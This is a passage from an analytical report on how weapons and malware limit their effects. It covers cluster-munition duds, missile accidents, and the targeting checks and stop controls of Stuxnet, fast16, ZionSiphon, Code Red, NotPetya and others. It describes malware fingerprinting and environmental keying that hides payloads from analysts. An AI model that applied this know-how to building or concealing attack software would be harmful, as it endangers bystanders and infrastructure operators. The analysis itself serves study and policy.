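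In Lebanon, about half the duds from normally opened shells had armed fully, compared with nine of 104 in Norway. At a 10% dud rate, half the duds is 5% of all bomblets. If the self-destruct mechanism failed a quarter of the time, as in Norway, about a fifth of all bomblets must have armed but failed to explode on impact. That seems high for mostly hard ground. More likely, the self-destruct mechanism also failed more often in Lebanon, or some of the shared detonators were bad. The bomblets dated from 1990, and slow-burning charges are sensitive to age, though the researchers doubted that age had made much difference.

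Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty that bans cluster munitions prompted the study's re-release. In its *Notice of Re-release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid argues that no newer cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions. The organisation clears these weapons and campaigns against them, and its notice adds no new field counts. However, it accepts one related group, sensor-fuzed weapons, as an alternative.

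### Sensor-fuzed weapons in Iraq and Yemen

The American CBU-105 bomb releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four small warheads called Skeets. As it falls, a Skeet uses infrared and laser sensors to detect vehicles. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) says that a Skeet that finds no vehicle is designed to destroy itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground. If that fails, a battery time-out should make it inert within minutes of landing. In theory this is better than the M85's design, because the back-up does not need a second explosion.

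According to Human Rights Watch, the US government claimed a failure rate below 1%. An earlier Pentagon report to Congress, which Human Rights Watch used for a table of US stockpiles, gave rates of 2.7% for one version of the bomb and 0.8% for another.

The record from Iraq is too thin to test the claimed reliability of better than 99%. US bombers dropped six CBU-105s on an Iraqi tank column on 1 April 2003, the first use in combat, according to AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003). During the advance on Kirkuk that month, an American air controller called for 16 more. That makes 22 bombs and 880 Skeets, if there were no other strikes. Human Rights Watch (2016) argues that multiple failures in Iraq cast doubt on the 99% figure. But a 1% failure rate would leave about nine duds among 880 Skeets, so without a count of the duds, "multiple failures" could mean that the bomb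 performed as claimed.

The evidence from Yemen is stronger. Human Rights Watch documented at least six CBU-105 strikes there after a Saudi-led coalition entered the war in 2015. In at least three of them, investigators or witnesses found canisters with Skeets still attached. After a strike on a cement factory's quarry in Amran in February 2016, workers photographed three canisters with a total of eight Skeets still attached, and another Skeet lying unexploded on the ground. If a single bomb fell, nine of its 40 Skeets failed, or 22%. At a 1% failure rate, the coalition would have had to drop 22 or 23 bombs on the quarry to leave nine duds. The number of bombs dropped is unknown, and the count of duds comes from photographs rather than a systematic search, so 22% is not a failure rate for the weapon.

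Even so, the American claim may be true by the standard in US policy. The 2008 policy on exports allows at most 1% unexploded ordnance "after arming". Jenzen-Jones explains that a Skeet arms only once it has left its canister and is spinning fast enough. One that crashes with its canister therefore never armed and doesn't count toward the 1%. The mine protocol similarly leaves out mines that never activate. The M85's promoters went further and advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, yet tests showed that rough handling could arm a supposedly harmless M85 and set it off. It is unclear whether the same is true of Skeets. Jenzen-Jones thinks their safety features make an explosion less likely when someone handles a dud, but do not make the dud safe.

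None of the Yemeni strikes that Human Rights Watch documented involved armoured vehicles, so nearly every Skeet should have had to self-destruct. That makes these strikes a harder test of the self-destruct mechanism than the attack on the tank column in Iraq. A strike on the port of Hodaida in December 2015 injured a woman and two children in their homes. Either a Skeet that mistook something for a target or fragments from one that self-destructed correctly could have caused the injuries.

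### Accidents with single weapons

For larger weapons, the evidence is a handful of accidents, which are more useful for identifying causes than for estimating failure rates. In 2010, a Fire Scout helicopter lost its control link and entered Washington's protected airspace. Its limiter was supposed to make it fly back to base by itself if the link was lost, but the limiter failed, which the US Navy blamed on a software fault. Operators regained control and landed the helicopter safely.

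On 1 July 2016 the crew of a Taiwanese patrol ship accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile from harbour during a drill. It flew about 75 kilometres and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain. The navy found that the crew had left the weapon system in combat mode instead of training mode. After launch, a tighter search area might have kept the missile away from the boat, and a finer target check, like the ship recognition in Norway's Naval Strike Missile, might have rejected the boat as a target. The missile may have worked as designed, but with limits too wide for a fishing ground.

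India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022. It landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan and killed no one. The Indian defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An air force inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. A geofence at the border or a self-destruct command should have ended the flight. Pakistan publicly asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India's public findings cover how the missile was launched but not whether it had such a mechanism or why it kept flying.

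On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an air-defence missile fell on the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian interceptor, which Ukraine disputed at the time, and Polish investigators later reached the same conclusion. An interceptor that misses its target should destroy itself in the air. The public findings address whose missile it was but don't establish why it reached the ground intact. A full explanation might reveal how the missile's fuze works, which neither Ukraine nor its allies would want Russia to know during the war.

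These four cases can't be turned into a failure rate, because armed forces rarely publish how often a limiter had to act and did. When an interceptor misses and blows itself up over an empty field, its limiter has worked, but there is no accident to investigate. Many failures also go unreported. These four became public because someone died, or because the weapon crossed a border or approached a capital. A missile that overran its limits and fell into the sea might never have made the news.

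## How does a cyber payload recognise its target and know when to stop?

A program that copies itself carries its limiters to every machine it reaches, and they have to work on each one, whereas an interceptor's self-destruct mechanism has to work only once. The limiters have to restrict both where the program spreads and where it runs its payload. Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, had loose limits on spreading and very strict ones on its payload.

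### Limits in malicious software since 1982

The survey by Raymond and colleagues lists the controls in 18 programs, from Elk Cloner in 1982 to Flame in 2012. The most basic control is a check for an earlier infection, which they trace to the Stoned virus of 1987. Stoned replaced a floppy disk's boot record, the code a computer reads first when it starts, and moved the original elsewhere on the disk. A second infection would have overwritten the original, so the virus skipped disks it had already infected.

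Many programs also check the operating system, often because the flaw they exploit exists only in certain versions. Language and location checks are more deliberate. The first version of the Conficker worm, released in 2008, did not infect machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or a Ukrainian network address. The MyDoom email worm of 2004 did not send itself to US government or military addresses.

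A program can use a date to trigger its payload or to shut itself down. The Michelangelo virus was programmed to delete data every 6 March. Code Red II and Welchia had expiry dates, and shut down permanently on 1 October 2001 and 1 January 2004 respectively. Counters limit how many times a program performs an action, such as Melissa's limit of 50 emails per victim. Remote removal, which Flame used, requires an operator to decide to remove the program and to have a working link to it.

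An attacker can also leave out self-copying. The people behind IXESHE, a 2009 spying campaign, sent targeted emails instead. Raymond and colleagues consider this more precise but less reliable, because such emails can arouse suspicion and usually work only if somebody opens a file or clicks on a link.

Few of these controls were there to protect bystanders. The Storm Worm shut down inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to study malware safely, which made it harder to analyse. A worm that doesn't keep reinfecting the same computer is harder to notice. An attacker who stops caring about secrecy has little reason to keep limits like these.

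### The five planes

Raymond and colleagues sort the possible controls into five planes, extending a scheme that one of them, Robert Fanelli, had helped to devise.

| Plane | What it covers | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic | The target's physical location | A person has to be on site, for example to leave an infected USB drive |
| Physical | Hardware and attached devices | Serial numbers, types of connected equipment |
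| Logical | Networks, operating systems and applications | Network addresses, protocols, software versions, language, date |
| Cyber persona | Identities in use on the machine | User names, email addresses, certificates |
| Supervisory | The people and systems in command | Orders to start, stop or redirect the program |

The middle three planes suit a program that must work on its own. A single check there can rule out many machines, because some communication protocols are used almost only in industrial control systems.

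This scheme has no close equivalent to a weapon's geofence. A program usually has to infer its location from its network address, which belongs to the logical plane and is unreliable for this purpose. Raymond and colleagues suggest that also examining nearby routers and gateways would give a better estimate.

They class a propagation counter as an active control, which is odd, because a counter needs no outside decision-maker.

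### Stuxnet's checks

Stuxnet became public in June 2010, when a Belarusian security firm reported it. Its apparent target was the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separate uranium isotopes. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the program went through a series of checks:

1. It exited if the machine ran an unsupported version of Windows or any 64-bit version.
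2. It looked for an existing infection and for a marker that apparently meant "do not infect".
3. It compared the machine's date with one in its settings, 24 June 2012, and exited if that date had passed.
4. It searched for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers.
5. It checked that the controller was a particular Siemens model, from the S7-315 family.
6. It counted the frequency converters connected to the controller and went ahead only if it found at least 33 from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Iran.

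Frequency converters set the speed of motors. Water systems and gas pipelines use them too, so no single item on the list identifies an enrichment plant, but the combination of items is much rarer than any one of them.

The first three checks determined whether Stuxnet would install itself, and the last two determined whether it would tamper with a controller. An office computer could therefore pass the first three, become infected and spread Stuxnet to other computers without any effect on physical machinery. Stuxnet could contact its operators' servers, but Symantec thought the key computers probably had no internet access, so the program had to contain everything it needed for the sabotage.

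Stuxnet contained a second payload, for a larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, and published accounts differ on what it targeted. Raymond and colleagues describe the target as six groups of 164 frequency converters. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes controllers that ran the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or linked groups, of 164 centrifuges each, for a total of up to 984. On this account, the payload attacked the centrifuges through gas pressure, not motor speed. Langner's version is more convincing because it draws on both the attack code and footage of the plant's equipment.

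Symantec found that the S7-417 code was disabled or unfinished, whereas Langner describes a working attack. Both may be right, since Langner analysed an earlier version uploaded to a public virus-scanning site in 2007. That version copied itself only through Siemens project files and had a stop date of 4 July 2009. According to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), nobody would have discovered the earlier version's attack without the later, cruder variant.

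### Did a bug let Stuxnet escape?

Raymond and colleagues say that Stuxnet was supposed to delete itself from a USB drive after three infections, and to delete itself after 21 days. They write that neither control worked and that the error let it infect systems in several countries, which led to its discovery.

Symantec disagrees on both counts. Its dossier treats the three-infection limit as working code and says it partly explains why, in the data, one infected machine usually led to only one more, though Symantec thinks the small number of recovered samples explains more of that pattern. According to Symantec, Stuxnet copied itself to a USB drive only if the infection was less than 21 days old, and the 21 days were never a deadline for self-deletion. Langner lists the idea that a programming error let Stuxnet break out of Natanz among the popular misconceptions about it.

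Symantec is the better source here because its analysts took the code apart, while Raymond and colleagues cite a blog post. The spread can be explained without a bug, because the counter limits how many machines each infected drive can infect, and Stuxnet can keep copying itself to new drives. Suppose each infected machine passes Stuxnet to one USB drive, and each drive infects three machines before the copy on it deletes itself. One machine leads to three more, those three lead to nine, and after ten rounds the total is 88,573 machines, even though every counter has worked correctly.

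Limiting the number of rounds of infection would have capped the total number of machines Stuxnet could infect. If each machine infected three others, four rounds would reach only 121 machines, including the first. Each copy already contained a log of the machines infected before it, which it could have used to count the rounds. The limit would have needed to cover local networks as well as USB drives, because Stuxnet spread through both.

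Symantec used those logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. From there the program spread to 1,800 network domains. Symantec attributes this spread to the victims' work with partner organisations, and suggests that the attackers may have accepted it in order to reach computers that had no network connection.

Stuxnet's expiry date came far too late to help. It fell three years after the programmers compiled the first of the later versions on 22 June 2009, and by the time it arrived, the program had been public for two years.

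### What spread and what broke

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, connecting from more than 155 countries. Roughly 60% were in Iran. The count includes only computers that could reach Stuxnet's control servers, so it misses isolated ones like those Stuxnet was meant to find.

Stuxnet's physical effect is much less certain. Langner calls the outcome at Natanz unclear because nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. No physical damage is known to have occurred elsewhere, though the owners of about 100,000 computers had to remove the infection.

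Of these 100,000 computers, only those that programmed Siemens controllers really tested the fingerprint check. Most of the others probably had no industrial controller attached, so there was nothing for the payload to damage even if the check was poor. Even if all 100,000 had been fair tests, a clean record would only show, with 95% confidence, that the check wrongly matches fewer than about one machine in 33,000.

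### One in a million, ten million times

An error rate of one in 33,000 would be dangerous in a program that spread more widely. Even a much better check can fail through sheer numbers. If a check wrongly matches one machine in a million, and the program reaches ten million machines, the expected number of wrong matches is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If there is one real target and the check recognises it, the payload runs on about eleven machines, ten of them bystanders, even though the check classifies about 99.9999% of machines correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong match is about 1 in 22,000.

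Limiting a program's spread reduces wrong matches as much as improving its target check by the same factor. If the check wrongly matches one machine in a million and the program reaches 100,000 machines, about as many as Stuxnet did, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Lowering that chance to 1% across ten million machines would require a check that wrongly matches only one machine in a billion.

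That level of accuracy is hard to demonstrate. Even to be 95% confident that wrong matches occur no more than once in a million checks, a designer would need about three million trials without one, on machines as varied as those outside the laboratory. The usual alternative is to combine several features and multiply the rates at which they occur. If one machine in 1,000 runs a certain program and one in 1,000 has a certain controller attached, then one in a million should have both.

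But that assumes the features are unrelated. Engineers install Step 7 to program Siemens controllers, so a machine with one is far more likely to have the other. If a tenth of the machines with the program also have the controller, the combined rate is one in 10,000, and ten million machines would produce 1,000 wrong matches. The wrong matches would also cluster, because plants that a company builds to the same design have the same fingerprint.

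### Environmental keying

Symantec could name the makers of the frequency converters because Stuxnet's code contained their identification numbers. Raymond and colleagues point out that if somebody had analysed Stuxnet before it damaged any centrifuges, Iran might have guessed the target and tightened its defences.

Environmental keying, which James Riordan and Bruce Schneier described in 1998, keeps such details out of the code. The programmer runs features of the target machine through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length, and encrypts the payload with that number as the key. Changing one character of the input produces a very different number, and there is no practical way to recover the input from the number. On each new machine, the program hashes the same kinds of features and tries the result as a key.

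An analyst can still see which kinds of features go into the key and start guessing their values, so a long key doesn't help if those values are easy to guess. Suppose there are 10,000 plausible software names and 1,000 plausible folder names. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second would get through all ten million in a hundredth of a second. A random 12-digit serial number would take up to 17 minutes. A random code of 20 letters and digits could take hundreds of trillions of years, but people rarely give folders random names.

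The spying program Gauss computed the key to its encrypted payload from the installed software and the system path, a list of folders that Windows searches for programs. Researchers had still not decrypted the payload in 2013, though both inputs sound guessable. It is unclear whether anyone has succeeded since, partly because an intelligence agency that did would have little reason to disclose it.

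With keying, a sloppy comparison can't set off the payload on a bystander's machine, because a wrong key practically never produces working code. Keying doesn't protect machines that share the target's features. If an organisation sets up 500 computers from the same template, and the key depends only on what is in that template, the payload will run on all 500.

Keying also makes early stops more likely, because it requires an exact match. Suppose the key depends on ten features, each with a 95% chance of staying the same for a year. All ten have a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of staying the same, so the payload has about a 40% chance of being useless after a year. An ordinary check that accepts any eight matches out of ten would miss the target only about 1% of the time, but it would also accept more of the wrong machines. Stuxnet's check for "at least 33" converters was similarly tolerant,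 because the plant would still match if it added converters, or if it lost some but still had at least 33.

Encryption can also keep other people from reusing a payload, but it stops the owner of an infected computer from finding out what the payload would do, or to whom.

### The intelligence behind a check

Raymond and colleagues conclude that control over such software is only as good as the intelligence that goes into it. Symantec thought the attackers behind Stuxnet would have needed the plant's control-system schematics to write the final version, and a copy of the equipment to test it on. It estimated that the work could have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers.

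The program fast16 shows how detailed a target fingerprint can be. Its main components were compiled in 2005, and SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) published the first analysis in April 2026. The program secretly changes the results of engineering simulations. It looks for software built with an Intel compiler, then for particular sequences of instructions inside that software. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for those sequences and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. The strongest matches included programs for crash tests, building design and water modelling, so the check was narrow but did not yet establish a single purpose.

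A few weeks later, Symantec's *Fast16* made the purpose clear. The paper identified two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes as well as explosions. The tampering begins only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium, which normally has a density of about 19, can reach that level only under the shock of an implosion bomb. A car maker with an infected copy of LS-DYNA would therefore still have got correct crash results. The payload recognises its target by what somebody is doing with the computer, which is much more specific than a list of the computer's parts.

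The targeting rules also needed upkeep. Fast16 has separate rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software, which suggests to Symantec that its developers followed their victims' updates over several years. They seem to have added a rule for one older build after the rule for a newer one. Symantec guesses that the users noticed something wrong and went back to the old version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. It isn't known how the users reacted or how much fast16 delayed them. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks that it probably came from the United States and that its operators used it against Iran.

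Fast16 limited its spread more crudely, by copying itself only to machines with local network addresses. This kept it from crossing the internet, but organisations everywhere use the same ranges of local addresses, so the check could not distinguish one company's network from another's. If somebody had carried an infected laptop to a different office, the machines there could also have passed the check. Fast16 also did not install itself where it found certain security products, which protected the operation from discovery.

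SentinelLABS describes the program as repeating its search for new machines until it reaches a failure threshold or an outside stop condition. Newer versions of Windows probably ended its use, because its driver, which does the tampering, doesn't run on Windows 7 or later. Obsolescence does limit old attack software, but the operator doesn't control when that happens.

ZionSiphon is almost the opposite case: its checks are elaborate but based on hardly any intelligence. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026), it first appeared in June 2025, just after the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel. The security firm Darktrace found that its payload, designed to tamper with chlorine and pressure at Israeli water plants, is supposed to run only if the machine has an Israeli network address and belongs to a desalination or water treatment system. Otherwise,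 the program is supposed to delete itself.

The three address ranges on its list contain about 1.4 million addresses, so the geographic condition alone would include many homes and offices. Most of the precision has to come from the second condition. The sample that Darktrace examined stops before reaching that condition on every machine, including the intended targets, because its country check fails even for addresses inside the ranges. Darktrace left open whether somebody had disabled the sample on purpose, set it up wrongly or not finished it. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* attributes the failure to an encoding error.

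The second condition, which is meant to recognise a desalination plant, is also flawed. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* reports that the program names and folders it looks for are fictional, and were probably guesses by a large language model. The check therefore can't recognise a real plant. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, also found errors in the self-destruct routine, so a copy in the wrong place might not remove itself as intended. Darktrace took the malware more seriously, as a sign that somebody was experimenting with attacks on industrial systems. Dragos doesn't consider it a credible threat to any plant, and the invented names are strong evidence for that view.

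Dragos estimates that attackers would need months of research on the specific plant, and probably a break-in to collect the details, to make such a weapon work. This makes it hard to set precise limits from the start, because the spying program that collects a target's fingerprint can't use that fingerprint as its own limiter and has to search with looser limits than the weapon that follows it.

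## Have cyber payloads stayed within their limits?

Attackers who do gather enough intelligence can build software that harms its target and little else, according to Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin. Their 2017 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* argues against the common belief that cyber weapons are indiscriminate by nature. It sets two conditions for a weapon that an attacker can use discriminately:

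1. The attacker can direct it at explicitly designated targets.
2. When the attacker does so, it minimises significant harm to everything else.

A program that recognises its target perfectly can still do a lot of harm elsewhere, for example by clogging networks on the way or wrecking a server that a hospital also uses.

### Four attacks that stayed on target

Bellovin, Landau and Lin base their case on four attacks that, in their view, did no significant damage beyond their targets. In Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, attackers flooded websites and servers with traffic until nobody could use them. Such traffic goes where the attacker sends it and doesn't copy itself. At Sony in 2014, intruders spent months exploring the company's network and working out what to destroy. Only Stuxnet had to detect by itself whether it had reached its target.

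The record is therefore less impressive than it looks. Three of the four attacks stayed on target mainly because people aimed them, so they are evidence for human control, not for built-in limiters. The limits were also loose in Estonia and Georgia, where the target was more or less a country's internet. The article also warns that floods of traffic can disrupt systems other than the target. If 10,000 home computers each send 10 megabits per second to one website, the combined 100 gigabits per second could fill some of its internet provider's links and cut off other customers.

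The article also describes Shamoon, which erased disks at the Saudi oil company Aramco in August 2012. A timer set it off at 11:08 on a chosen morning. It copied itself through shared network drives, so the layout of Aramco's network limited its spread to the company.

### Three causes of overrun

Attack software can do harm outside its intended bounds for three reasons. Its limiter may be faulty, it may have no limiter for that kind of harm, or its limiter may work but the harm may still reach people who depend on the target. Although the third case also harms bystanders, it isn't strictly a limiter error, because the program never acted out of bounds.

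The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Testing can find a faulty limiter, but it can't supply one that the designer left out. To avoid harming people who depend on the target, an attacker needs intelligence about all of them, which no check on the target itself can provide.

| Case | Intended bound | Limiter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | One copy per machine | Check for an existing copy, with a one-in-seven exception | Copies piled up until machines failed |
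| Code Red, 2001 | Spread until the 19th of the month, then attack one website | The infected machine's clock | Stopped on time, then broke out again on 1 August |
| Welchia, 2003 | Run until the end of 2003 | End date | Disrupted networks months before the date |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Probably organisations in Ukraine | None tied to Ukraine | Spread worldwide, with damage of about $10 billion |
| Viasat attack, 2022 | Probably Ukraine's satellite communications | The attackers' choice of modems | Disabled modems across Europe |

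The bounds in the last two rows are inferences from the circumstances, since the attackers never announced any.

### The Morris worm's faulty check

Morris's worm checked whether a computer already had a copy of it. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, Morris let the worm skip this check one time in seven because he feared that administrators would make their machines falsely report a copy. As a second limit, he designed the worm to die when a computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

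Both limits depended on his guess about how often copies would arrive. On a machine that restarts weekly, the one-in-seven rule leaves one extra copy by the end of the week if a copy arrives each day, and 1,440 if one arrives every minute.

The worm had other faults besides the exception. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) found that the check took place only after a copy had arrived on a machine. The court describes the check as coming before the copying, but Spafford's account is more reliable because he worked from reconstructed versions of the code. When two copies met on a machine, the program marked one of them at random to quit. The marked copy first worked through much of its password guessing, so duplicates ran side by side in the meantime. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Another error often forced each copy to infect one more local machine on every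 pass through its main loop. If Spafford is right, the worm would probably have overloaded some machines even without the exception.

The worm reached thousands of computers, and dealing with it cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard arranged an anonymous message with instructions for administrators on how to kill the worm, but it got through too late because the network was clogged. Bellovin, Landau and Lin agree that the worm fails their test, which requires that a program's way of spreading not itself become a major disruption.

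### Code Red and the wrong clocks

Code Red infected web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software. According to *Code-Red Worms*, an analysis by the San Diego internet measurement group CAIDA, the worm read the date from each machine's clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, flooded a White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant.

The first version, from July 2001, also had a presumably unintended limiter. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so all of them tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly found machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. A version without this fault appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

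At midnight, Universal Time, most of those machines stopped spreading the worm, as the date rule required. Moore and Shannon (2001) point out in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that more machines would otherwise have been infected. But the rule probably prevented few infections. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) found in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that the number of copies had levelled off a few hours earlier, because the worm had already reached most of the servers it could infect.

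Code Red's payload failed. It targeted the website's numerical address instead of its name, and it attacked only if something at that address responded, so it was easy to sidestep. Nearly all the harm came from the worm's spread. Its probes crashed printers, routers and modems that it could not infect. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, cites a recovery cost of $2.6 billion, which includes the later worm Code Red II.

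Nobody was sure what would happen when the calendar returned to the 1st. CERT/CC (2001), the American centre that coordinated responses to such attacks, noted that analysts disagreed about how infected machines would behave. It still predicted a new outbreak on 1 August, because some computers had the wrong date and would still be spreading the worm. On the eve of that date, Bellovin (2001), in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, called this explanation less plausible. When another participant in the email discussion warned of new copies of the worm instead, Bellovin replied that this hazard wasn't specific to 1 August. (He is the same Bellovin who later co-wrote the article on discriminate weapons.)

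The outbreak came, and by midnight on 1 August Moore and colleagues had counted about 275,000 addresses spreading the worm. Staniford and colleagues attribute the outbreak to machines with inaccurate clocks. A fresh release would have looked much the same from outside, so the count can't rule one out, but inaccurate clocks are enough to explain the outbreak.

It takes very few wrong clocks. Suppose that *N* servers are vulnerable, *n* of them are still spreading the worm, and each infects *K* others per hour at first. In the standard model of an epidemic, which Staniford and colleagues used, the time until half the servers are infected is

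*t* = ln(*N*/*n* − 1) / *K*

The estimate of *K*, the initial growth rate of infections, was about 0.7 per hour for August. At that rate, with 275,000 vulnerable servers and 1,000 wrong clocks, half the servers are infected after 8 hours. With a single wrong clock, it takes about 18 hours, so correcting 999 of the 1,000 clocks would have delayed the spread by only about ten hours.

The pause gave owners a week and a half to repair their servers, but most didn't. Each day, Moore and colleagues probed a random 10,000 of the servers infected in July. Only about a third had been patched before the worm returned, and the share then rose to 64%. Staniford and colleagues had inferred from the worm's slower growth in August that slightly more than half were already fixed, but the direct survey is better evidence.

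Code Red's rule was especially fragile because it repeated every month, so the worm could infect machines with correct clocks again each month. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released on 4 August, had a final date instead. After that date, a copy that reached a machine with a correct clock would stop at once, so only machines with wrong clocks could keep the worm going. Code Red II stopped spreading on schedule on 1 October, while the original kept returning monthly. However, Code Red II had also installed a back door that gave outsiders full control of the machine, and the end date did not close it.

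### Welchia's end date

Welchia appeared in August 2003 and spread through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm. It removed Blaster from the machines it infected and tried to install Microsoft's patch, so its author may have meant well. Its built-in end date of 1 January 2004 is consistent with that.

But Welchia looked for new machines by sending out large numbers of test messages, which overloaded networks within days. Press reports at the time blamed it for disrupting the US Navy's internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks, though Bellovin, Landau and Lin attribute the trouble at Air Canada to Blaster. Both worms were spreading on the same networks, so they are easy to confuse. Welchia's end date was about four and a half months away, so even if it worked on every machine, it could only shorten the aftermath. Nothing in the worm effectively limited the traffic that did the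 damage. A daily cap on the test messages would have been more useful than the end date.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, companies in Ukraine received a destructive program called NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The United States, Britain and other governments blame Russia's military intelligence service, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020. Russia denies responsibility.

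The way NotPetya was released suggests that it was aimed at Ukraine. It went out through M.E.Doc, software that businesses use to file Ukrainian taxes, on the eve of a Ukrainian public holiday. About three-quarters of the early detections by ESET, a Slovak security firm, were in Ukraine, though that count covers only machines that run ESET's products. But the choice of where to release NotPetya did not limit where it could spread. From each infected machine, it spread to others that it could reach on the company's internal network, and a multinational's internal network crosses borders.

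The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser together reported losses of roughly $2.3 billion. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired a government estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. That total is rough, but six companies account for more than a fifth of it, so the order of magnitude is believable. The victims included a hospital system in Pennsylvania, and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft, also reported an attack that day.

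An essay in War on the Rocks suggests that concerns about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks may be exaggerated, and that the effects may be temporary. NotPetya supports only the second claim. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, but the attack cost the company up to $300 million.

The attackers had the data to build a much better limiter. ESET's Anton Cherepanov found that their back door in M.E.Doc collected each company's EDRPOU number, the official identifier for organisations in Ukraine. They could have used it to choose which companies received NotPetya. To stop NotPetya from spreading from a firm's Kyiv office to its headquarters abroad, every copy would also have needed to check its surroundings before running. NotPetya did contain checks, including one for a marker file that made it leave a machine alone, but none of them concerned Ukraine.

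The operators may not have regarded the wider damage as an error. Craig Williams of Cisco's security research group argued that they intended it as a punishment for anyone who did business in Ukraine. The attack on Rosneft is weak evidence against this, because operators who wanted to hurt foreign companies might have accepted some damage at home. If Williams is right, NotPetya was never meant to stay within Ukraine, so its spread to other countries did not exceed its intended scope.

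Bellovin, Landau and Lin, writing before NotPetya, argue that discriminate cyber weapons are possible and that states have used some. NotPetya is consistent with both claims, but it makes their four cases a weaker basis for predicting the next attack. The people behind it could write capable software and knew a great deal about their victims, yet they released it without a target check.

### Viasat and the wind turbines

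About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled customers' modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They used the service's management network to send commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The European Union, Britain and the United States hold Russia responsible.

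Whether this attack stayed within its limits depends on what the attackers were targeting. If they were targeting the satellite service, which Ukraine's armed forces used, the attack stayed within its target, and the turbines were affected because their operators depended on the same service. If they were targeting only users in Ukraine, most of the disabled modems were outside the target, and the attack lacked a filter by country. A satellite operator normally knows where its modems are, so the attackers could probably have filtered them by country, at least if they had time to find the records.

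The attackers showed some restraint, or perhaps just had limited access. The attack hit one consumer-oriented part of the network, and Viasat reported no effect on the aircraft and government customers it managed directly. The code itself seems to have added no limits of its own. SentinelLABS analysed a wiping program that it linked to the attack and found it generic, built to erase whatever storage it found on a device without checking for a particular owner or country.

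The turbines lost their data link but kept generating power in automatic mode. Bellovin, Landau and Lin point out that connected systems can often handle a lost connection but may not detect data that is wrong or late. An attack that corrupted the turbines' data instead of cutting it off might have done more damage with the same number of modems.

They also give an example in which even a perfect target check would not prevent unintended harm. An attacker disables the mail server of an enemy's foreign ministry, but the health ministry relies on the same server. The program has hit exactly the machine its operator designated. The operator could not have predicted the harm without knowing that the health ministry also depended on that server.

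### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent destructive attacks provide little evidence about built-in checks, because the best-documented ones either failed or didn't need any.

ZionSiphon, the program aimed at Israeli water plants, is the clearest case with a reported check. The limit has held only because a faulty country check stops the program everywhere, including on its intended targets. ZionSiphon can also copy itself to USB drives, so a corrected version would depend on its invented plant names to limit it on many more machines. Nobody has established a link to a state. According to The Hacker News, the code contains messages of support for Iran, Palestine and Yemen, but anyone could have written those.

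In September 2025, Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that US prosecutors hold responsible for NotPetya, wiped data at a single Ukrainian grain logistics company, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*. A Russian-aligned spying group had broken into the company in July with a phishing email and, researchers at ESET believe, later handed its access to Sandworm. Antoniuk mentions no target check in the wiping software and no victims outside the company. The attackers had little use for a check, because the network had already been breached and they could pick their victim by hand.

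This resembles the attack on Sony more than it resembles NotPetya. It is slower, and each new victim takes more work, which limits the damage even when the attackers aren't trying to limit it. One company is not enough to show that Sandworm has permanently changed its methods.

### The programs that nobody has found

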